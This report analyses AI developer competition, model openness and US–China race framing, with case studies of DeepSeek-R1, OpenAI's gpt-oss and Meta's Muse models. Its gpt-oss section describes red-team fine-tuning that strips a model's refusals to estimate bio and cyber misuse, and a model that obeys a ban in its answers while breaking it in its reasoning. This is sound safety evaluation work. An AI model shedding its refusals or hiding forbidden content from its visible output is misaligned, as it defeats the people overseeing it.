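# Competition between AI developers, openness, and the effects of treating AI as a geopolitical contest

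## The two claims and how they can be tested

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. The American leaders are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American front-runners with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, name four of these developers as closing in on the American lead: the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the e-commerce group Alibaba.

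The size of that lead depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into a single index, on which every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Both can be right, because Epoch AI measures the gap in months, while Stanford's researchers compared scores on tests that are quickly becoming too easy for the models. In June 2026, 36% of American adults thought China was ahead and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

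People who follow AI competition often make two compatible claims about it. The first is that commercial competition pushes developers to publish more, charge less and improve faster. The second is that treating AI mainly as a contest between nations polarises policy and leaves less room for cooperation on safety. The technology blog Interconnected came close to making both claims in a 2025 post, which welcomed a case where a Chinese release had prompted an American one but complained that the two countries otherwise compete mostly by taking things away from each other. However, "publish more", "polarises" and "less room" are too vague to check against a case without clearer definitions.

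### Five kinds of openness

Developers use the word "open" for very different releases. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) criticizes the practice of promoting models as "open source" when the public can download the weights but seldom gets the data behind them. It helps to distinguish five things.

| Kind of openness | What the developer releases | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
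| Weights | The trained parameters, meaning the numbers that make the model work | Run the model on their own machines, change it, and keep it even if the developer has second thoughts |
| Reasoning traces | The intermediate text that the model writes before its answer | Follow how the model reached an answer, or train another model on the text |
| Methods | Papers, training code and tools | Repeat the techniques and improve on them |
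| Training data | The material the model learned from, or a detailed account of it | Look for copyrighted or private material, and for test questions that leaked into training |
| Safety evidence | Results of tests for dangerous abilities and of safeguards, with enough detail to check | Judge for themselves whether the model was fit to release |

A developer can be open about some aspects of a model and closed about others. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and showed users the full reasoning trace. It did not release the training data, so *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies R1 as "open weights" rather than fully open source.

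The same split appears across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models, testing and users. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose main models have open weights, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also had open-weight flagship models and were far more influential, averaged 30. Four companies that kept their flagship weights closed (Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI) averaged about 40 on the index's figures. So a company that releases its weights may still disclose less than one that does not. Most companies publish some safety test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out the detail an outsider would need to repeat the test.

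### Competition and openness

According to the first claim, a developer that publishes something its rivals keep back gains users, reputation, or outside programmers who build on the release. The rivals notice that they are losing some of these and publish something comparable. Outsiders then get better models, cheaper ones, or more to inspect. Interconnected described this kind of response when OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, writing that DeepSeek had "pushed OpenAI to be more open".

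Any of these links can fail. Publishing may not benefit a developer, because rivals can use what it reveals. Interconnected explains that OpenAI and other American developers at first hid their models' full reasoning traces because they saw them as valuable property that competitors could use for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. That worry has since grown. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*. Rivalry therefore gives developers reasons both to publish and to hide their work, and the first claim holds only where the reason to publish is stronger.

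A rival may also respond by publishing only what it can spare. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. A company that opens an older model while selling its newest one has become more open, but by less than it may appear. Competition may not speed up improvement either. Economists have found an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation, in which more rivalry increases innovation up to a point and then weakens the incentive to invest.

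A case supports the claim only if the follower changed its plans after the rival's release. The evidence is stronger if a record from the time shows the people who decided giving the rival as their reason. It also helps if the follower opened up in the same respect as the rival (for example, both released weights or both released traces), and if companies less exposed to that rival changed less. The last link needs evidence that outsiders used what they got.

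A release would count against the claim if the company had decided on it before the rival moved, or if it came with new secrecy elsewhere, such as open weights with a thinner safety report. Broader evidence against the claim would be a fall in disclosure as competition rises. The Transparency Index's average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which looks like such a fall, but the comparison is shaky. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions between the two editions, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company had submitted a report the year before. Among companies scored in both years, Meta fell by 29 points, OpenAI by 14 and Amazon by 2. Comparing the same companies removes the effect of new entrants but not the effect of the new questions.

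Wan and colleagues also offer a different account of the incentives. Five companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. If they are right, competition would stop such companies from becoming very secretive but would not make them much more open.

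### The national contest and cooperation on safety

The second claim starts with what leaders say. President Trump has described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and Pew Research Center notes that President Biden also stressed keeping the technology away from adversaries such as China. Once people accept that picture, a rule that slows American developers starts to look like help for the rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win. People then divide into camps, one focused on winning and the other on caution. Finally, safety talks lose the support they need, and in Abiri's account international coordination shrinks to "toothless declarations of principle". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy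 in Beijing, used the usual term for this last effect when she told the news site Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

"Polarisation between camps" can mean that Republicans and Democrats move apart on AI, or that the United States and China do. One can rise while the other falls, since two parties that agree on little else may agree about China. Because presidents of both parties have treated China as the rival, that framing alone cannot explain why their voters differ. There must be another cause, perhaps the different policies each party has attached to it.

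Polarisation is also a change over time, so a single poll cannot show it. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This gap is on the relevant question, but it was measured only once. Axios (2026) compares two years and finds that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. However, a company's reputation is a weak proxy for views on safety talks.

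Even if the gap between the parties has really widened, the causes could be domestic. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 American state legislators and followed several AI bills through debate between 2019 and 2022, when support often crossed party lines. They name four things that can make a new issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who lobbies, and which older policy field the issue gets attached to. Rivalry with China could be one of several ways politicians define the problem. Attributing a party split to the race framing therefore requires showing that lobbying, or an older dispute about the size of government, would not have produced the split anyway.

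### A contest and the description of one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of the AI race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The second claim depends on this distinction, because developers who are racing may cut corners on safety whether or not anyone mentions nations. In that case, it would be a mistake to blame the national framing.

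Scholars disagree about how far AI development is a race between nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the US–China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and that the actual race is mostly between American companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could contain one in military uses. Describing AI development as a national race may also create one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into starting.

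Two experiments come close to separating the effects of competition from the effects of describing it as a contest between nations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) set up a contest with no countries in it. Paired players chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. In exploratory analysis, they found that players chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so, and more often when behind. The effect of race position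 is fragile, since it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Still, players cut corners under competitive pressure without any talk of nations.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested the effect of wording alone. Americans read a message about staying ahead of China, the danger of an arms race, or common humanity, or they read no message. They then said whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The message about staying ahead changed little. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, cutting agreement with military investment by 27%. But everyone in the study, including those who read no message, had first been told that "an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore compares more race talk with less, and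 doesn't show how people would have answered without any.

Talk of technological rivalry between countries can influence people. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised experiment in which reminders of the technology conflict made internet users in China more willing to share their data with private companies. This result does not show whether such reminders also lower support for safety talks.

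### Testing for crowding out

The claim that the race framing crowds out cooperation means that cooperation would have had more attention, trust or votes without that framing. A fair test requires first specifying what the two are supposed to compete for, and where. The framing should then grow before support for cooperation shrinks. This growth can be measured. CSET's *Mainframes*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats rhetoric about AI as an indicator of whether attitudes are becoming more competitive. Other explanations, such as a change of government or a trade dispute, have to be weaker, and cooperation must have disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes governments that do not coordinate on AI rules at all, while joint research on those rules has continued and even intensified,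 with American and Chinese specialists meeting at Fudan University in March 2026. Any measure of cooperation therefore has to include both official meetings and research workshops.

If people or governments want both military investment and cooperation, that is evidence against crowding out. In GovAI's study, answers about the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.05, whereas a straight trade-off would have produced a strongly negative one. Other evidence bears on the earlier step, in which caution comes to look like helping the rival. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters, when forced to choose in 2026, preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. But officials negotiate treaties, and a view that is rare among the public may be common among them. Rivalry can also be a reason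 to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control agreements while each regarded the other as its main enemy.

The timing of events can be misleading evidence for both claims. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the summer before, so it was not a response to R1, though someone who knew only the two dates and Sacks's remark could easily have thought it was. Plans and statements from before an event are better evidence than explanations given after it, and the best evidence is a comparison with a developer, party or country that faced the same pressures without the rivalry.

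## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights, 2025

After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no language model with publicly downloadable weights until August 2025, when it released two. DeepSeek had released R1 six and a half months earlier. The episode is a good test of whether competition makes developers more open, because the dates are certain and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about the question while the company was still deciding.

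### From R1 to gpt-oss

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI had launched the first widely used model of this type, o1, in 2024, but showed users only an outline of the trace. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 matched o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It published the weights and a technical report, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and developers bill by the token.)

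In the technical report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out a method that other developers could copy. They took an ordinary language model and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for marking off its reasoning in the required format, and the researchers compared that reward with those of the other 15:

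advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This stage used no worked examples, yet the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself the researchers added thousands of example answers and further rounds of training.

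On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that still showed only an outline of its reasoning. Altman took questions on Reddit the same day, and someone asked about releasing weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied the reply onto his blog. Altman said OpenAI was discussing the idea and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He also said that some colleagues disagreed and that it was "not our current highest priority".

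On 6 February OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a much fuller account of o3-mini's reasoning. On 31 March Altman promised an open-weight model within months, and on 5 August OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

### What each release included

| | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini after 6 February | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT, which allows almost any use | None, since people could use it only through OpenAI's services | Apache 2.0, which also allows almost any use |
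| Weights | Public | Private | Public |
| Reasoning trace | Full | A tidied version | Full |
| Methods | Training steps and many settings, plus some tools | A brief outline | Detailed architecture, but training only in outline |
| Training data | Private | Private | Private |

R1 and gpt-oss differ most in how much their developers disclosed about methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 "experts", or subnetworks, and a standard routing component picks four of them for each token, which reduces the computing power needed to run the model. The card says little about the training data beyond its size ("trillions of tokens") and its focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said before the release that OpenAI had built the models only from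 publicly known components. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports Patel's view that this was deliberate, because it let the company publish something useful without revealing how its best models work.

Outsiders used both releases. The search company Perplexity published an "uncensored" version of R1. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake as early partners, which explored uses such as running the models on their own premises to keep data secure. Researchers could also measure things that developers normally keep private. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model used 2.6 times as much energy per completed answer as the smaller one.

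gpt-oss exposes its full reasoning trace, unlike o3-mini, largely because its weights are open. A developer cannot hide the text a model produces on someone else's machine. OpenAI separately chose to leave the trace alone during training, rather than reward the model for reasoning that looked good, and argues that this can help people detect misbehaviour. In one of its examples, a developer forbids the model to say "5" in any form. The model obeys in its answers but writes the number freely in its reasoning. OpenAI advises developers not to show raw traces to their users, since they can contain false or harmful material.

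### How much of this was DeepSeek's doing

The case for DeepSeek's influence is strongest for o3-mini. OpenAI launched that model with its old reasoning display 11 days after R1 came out, and changed the display six days later. TechCrunch (2025) reported that the company was acting "in response to pressure from rivals", including DeepSeek. OpenAI instead told TechRadar that users found the reasoning useful and trusted answers more when they could follow it (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*). Both explanations can be true, since many of those users had just seen R1.

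OpenAI had known for months that people liked to see a model's reasoning. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, wrote in a post quoted by Mezha.Media (2025) that when the company briefed people before o1's first release, watching the reasoning live was usually what convinced them. OpenAI still chose to hide it. *Reasoning in High Gear* lists two rivals that showed their reasoning before R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, both released in late 2024, although Interconnected credits R1 with being the first. OpenAI did not respond to either of them, but changed course when R1 became hugely popular. This fits the idea that a developer becomes more open when it starts to lose users because of its secrecy.

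The evidence about gpt-oss is more mixed. In the same Reddit session, Altman said that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. This is close to the evidence one would want, because a decision-maker was connecting a rival to his company's position at the time. But he also said that discussions about open weights were under way, and there is no public record of when they began. Open weights were not the company's top priority on 31 January, but it had publicly promised them by 31 March.

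Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, gives other explanations from people in the industry. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek, and pointed to customers that ChatGPT could not serve, such as a bank that will not let data leave its own systems or a factory whose machines are offline. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought an open model would let OpenAI handle a whole project for such a customer without using another company's model. Both explanations also involve competition, but with more companies than DeepSeek. Altman himself had mocked Meta in March, whose licence restricted services with more than 700 million monthly users.

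Meta had been releasing open weights since 2023, but this had not led OpenAI to do the same. Meta's models were no further behind closed models than R1 was. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long before each open release a public closed model had first reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for R1. R1 differed from Meta's models in that it could reason, showed its work, cost far less than o1, and was Chinese.

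DeepSeek's nationality mattered at least to how OpenAI presented its decision. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that open models would help "democratic AI" prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's version. In the same post, he said that closed models protect America's strategic advantage. The national contest was therefore a reason for both openness and secrecy, so it cannot by itself explain which models OpenAI opened.

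Anthropic also competed with DeepSeek in 2025 but kept its models closed, so the rivalry was not enough to make every developer release weights. Most likely, DeepSeek added urgency to an idea OpenAI was already discussing, while customers and Meta gave the company further reasons to act on it. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would eventually have released an open model without DeepSeek.

### Where open-weight models stood, then and now

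At launch, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own models on tests of general ability. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini, a recent small reasoning model, on most of them. Asked about Chinese models, OpenAI told reporters that others could run those tests and "make up their own minds". The testing firm Artificial Analysis soon ran such tests, and Interconnected reported the results in an update. gpt-oss-120b was the most capable American open-weight model, and it was more efficient than DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B but ranked behind both.

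All of those models are now far from the frontier. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI. By Raschka's measure it was 93 days behind the best public closed models, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

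It is less clear whether open models are catching up. SemiAnalysis found that the time they take to match the first closed model halves with each generation. Raschka's figures show no steady fall, and recent lags at release range from 64 to 175 days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, compared with the four months it found for early 2026. The gap also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

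### Testing gpt-oss for misuse

A company can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous user, but it cannot recall open weights once people have copied them. People with copies can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to fine-tune it as an attacker would.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could improve gpt-oss-120b but not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which nearly eliminated its refusals without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and a range of expert data,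 and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is rated "High" if it could, for instance, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that level, as the baseline. The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of hard-to-find practical knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. Like every other model in the study, it failed all five simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

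The study could have underestimated the danger because Wallace and colleagues had little training data, used simple tools, and did not add back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

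OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, and competitors' releases affected the answer. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an updated R1, the strongest open model it had available. During this work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its own comparison and concluded from their performance that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them, which strengthens its conclusion.

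The reasoning is fair for a single release, but if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, every release makes the next easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. That level has risen quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

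### Distillation and hidden reasoning

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This works far better when the answers include reasoning traces, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and said that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini. R1's licence expressly allows others to distil it too.

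In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and said it was working with the US government to protect the most capable models from "adversaries and competitors". This wording presented a commercial complaint as a national one. Interconnected notes that little came of the accusation at the time, but the dispute has since grown into the federal accusations against six Chinese companies.

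The public evidence does not settle whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs to train R1. Goldman mentions indications that DeepSeek used o1's outputs to start R1's reasoning. In a later, expanded version of their paper, Guo and colleagues reply that the underlying model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of that initial training. The experiment with no worked examples also counts in their favour, since the model's scores rose through trial and error on problems with checkable answers. But it does not rule out a contribution from OpenAI's outputs, because the initial training gave the model plausible solutions to try. o1 never showed its full reasoning, so anyone copying it through normal use could have taken only answers and outlines.

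OpenAI hid o1's traces to get this protection, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Even after the February change, users saw a version that the model had reorganised. Brown confirmed that these were not the raw traces, and OpenAI explained that the raw text is hard to understand. A tidied version is easier to read, but it is also likely to be worse training material for a competitor.

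OpenAI had earlier cited the risk that Chinese firms would exploit its technology as one reason for not releasing open models. It accepted that risk with gpt-oss, but for a model whose secrets it could lose without much harm. Goldman had pointed out in April that OpenAI could not give away something that competed with its paid products, and Rao expected a model that was big but not too big. A company that is behind has less to protect, which may be why DeepSeek could publish its best model in full while OpenAI published one below its best.

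### Prices and progress

The clearest effect was on price. Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Open weights also push prices down because any company with suitable computers can sell access to the model, so the developer cannot set the price. Soon after the release of gpt-oss-120b, customers could use it through the marketplace OpenRouter for $0.50 per million output tokens, according to UNU's *OpenAI's Strategic Shift*. That was less than a quarter of DeepSeek's January price for R1, though gpt-oss-120b was a somewhat weaker model.

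OpenAI did not develop o3-mini in response to R1, since it had already announced the model in December 2024. But R1 may have led OpenAI to release it on more generous terms. OpenAI gave o3-mini to free users 11 days after R1 appeared, the first time they had been able to use a reasoning model in ChatGPT.

In July 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. Customers who can use a smaller model have saved much more than those who want the strongest open one.

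R1 clearly helped companies trailing the leaders. It gave them a tested recipe, a model to build on and permission to distil it, and Goldman notes that many Chinese reasoning models followed. There is much less evidence that R1 sped up the leaders. Altman promised better models in response to it, but OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. Faster imitation could also weaken the incentive to lead, because a company that expects rivals to match its new model within three or four months has less time to earn back what it spent. Such a company also has more reason to hide the model's reasoning.

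## Meta's release policy and the case for American open models

From 2023, Meta let the public download the weights of its best language models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept theirs closed. In April 2026 it launched a new flagship with closed weights, and in August it went back to releasing the weights of some models but not others. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, advocated openness before and after both changes. His principles therefore cannot explain their timing, and Meta's market position may explain it better.

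### From Llama to Muse

In a July 2024 letter, quoted on the blog Intelligibberish, Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the world's best shot" at spreading opportunity and security. By "open source" he meant public weights, since Meta kept the training data for its open-weight Llama models private. He was more guarded in a 2025 letter, quoted on the website Wizcazea. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence widely, but he expected it to raise "novel safety concerns".

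By 2025 users were lukewarm about Llama, and Meta rebuilt its AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The public could not download the division's first model, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, but also reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include open models.

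| Model | Launch | Are the weights public? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No | Use through Meta's own services |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0, as for gpt-oss |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Not at launch, but Meta released an open version of Spark on 15 October | Paid access at first, then a custom licence for the open version |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | No | Paid access |
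| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | No | Paid access |

Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark into a model with 30 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). The open version of Spark is 27 times as large, but Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two powerful Apple desktop computers could run it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the open version is Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he points out that Meta had already moved on to Spark 1.3.

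Meta had also launched its two Wonder models three days earlier. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called them the company's most capable, and Meta offered them only through its own paid services. It released Ember on similar terms. *Muse Ember* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, found no mention of open weights in Meta's announcement and noted that Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary.

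### Why a company might give a model away

A company that sells access to its models loses money by giving them away, because others can then sell access to the same models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and uses its models in Facebook and Instagram. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg pointed out that selling access was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue.

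In return, Meta benefits from other people's work. By the day Glimmer came out, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had adapted several widely used programs to run it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) also reports that the company Unsloth was preparing optimised versions. Meta can use improvements like these when it runs models for its own users.

A hypothetical example shows when this exchange is profitable. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year running its models. If it releases the weights, outsiders find savings worth 5% of that bill, but the company loses 80% of the profit it could make from selling access.

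| | Saving on running costs | Possible profit from selling access | Profit lost by releasing | Net effect of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising company with a mediocre model | $200 million | $100 million | $80 million | Gain of $120 million |
| The same company with a strong model | $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million | Loss of $600 million |
| Company that lives by selling access | $200 million | $5 billion | $4 billion | Loss of $3.8 billion |

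With these figures, releasing the weights makes financial sense only while the potential profit from selling access is below $250 million. A better model raises that profit by more than it raises the saving from release. An advertising company can therefore have equally good reasons to release a mediocre model's weights and to withhold its successor's.

Rising costs matter less directly. The money spent on training is gone whether or not the company releases the finished model, so it should not affect that decision, but the cost of training does affect whether the company trains another. Meta trained Wonder in a data centre that uses power on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Spending of that kind is easier to justify to investors if the model will bring in its own revenue.

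Meta can drive down its rivals' prices with closed models too, though people sometimes suggest that this is why it releases weights. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Zuckerberg presented the low price of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, as an attack on the "very high margins" of other developers. Meta and Google can both afford such prices because advertising pays for their models.

Closed access also gives Meta data that it doesn't receive when people run downloaded models themselves. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, Meta launched Spark 1.2 with a discount of more than 90% for developers who let it train future models on their prompts and the replies.

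The licences fit the same reasoning. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed Glimmer's simple terms as an improvement on the old Llama licences. The much more valuable Muse Spark Open has stricter terms. Lambert explains that a company using it in products must display the words "Built with Muse", and needs a separate agreement with Meta if the company's total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. These conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear who may train other models on them. Small companies can use Spark for free, while Meta keeps the right to charge the cloud companies that could earn a lot from it.

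### Do followers open and leaders close?

The arithmetic suggests that developers open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead. OpenAI opened only models weaker than its best, and Anthropic opened none, so both fit this pattern reasonably well.

Meta does not fit this pattern, because it was behind when it closed its flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Life After Llama* reported that the model led on some health and multimodal tests (those that mix text with images or other media) but fell short in coding and in working as an agent. By October Meta had nearly caught up. Lambert placed its Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests, and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta opened Spark that same week, when it was an older model and Meta had something better to sell.

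A more accurate rule is that developers open the models they do not need to sell. Ember fits this rule even though it is Meta's smallest Muse model and much less capable than Wonder, because it leads on price. In *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Meta said that no model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard scored higher for less money per task. If Meta released the weights, other companies could host Ember and compete for the customers Meta wants.

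Chinese developers have mostly released the weights of their best models, and all of them trailed the American leaders. In the spring and early summer of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax each published a new open-weight model, according to AI-Radar. But Taipei Times (2026) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had always kept its models closed, although it too was behind the Americans and had plenty of advertising revenue, so neither trailing the leaders nor having such revenue is enough to make a company open.

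Alibaba kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025, Digital Today reported, and in April 2026 it launched more models that people could use only through its own services. In the same week, Z.ai kept its GLM-5-Turbo model closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says these teams are closing models because they need to make money. Z.ai and MiniMax had recently gone public, which added to the pressure. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* describes both companies' April decisions as part of a broader move towards closed or mixed policies.

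Alibaba then made Qwen3.7-Max, at the time the most capable Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, and kept it closed too. The company was still giving away smaller models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and its choices so far are consistent with the arithmetic.

However, on 27 July Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the same index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Alibaba soon promised to open its next model too. Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba launched that model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August and said the weights would follow a week later. Alibaba had never before opened a model from its top "Max" line.

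This looks like competition making a developer more open. It is harder to sell access to a closed model when customers can download one of similar quality. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, also links the decision to the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies with open models. But Alibaba may also have been responding to President Xi Jinping, who told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, ten days before Moonshot released its weights, that the world should encourage open source. It is hard to tell how much each influence mattered without a statement from the people at Alibaba who made the decision.

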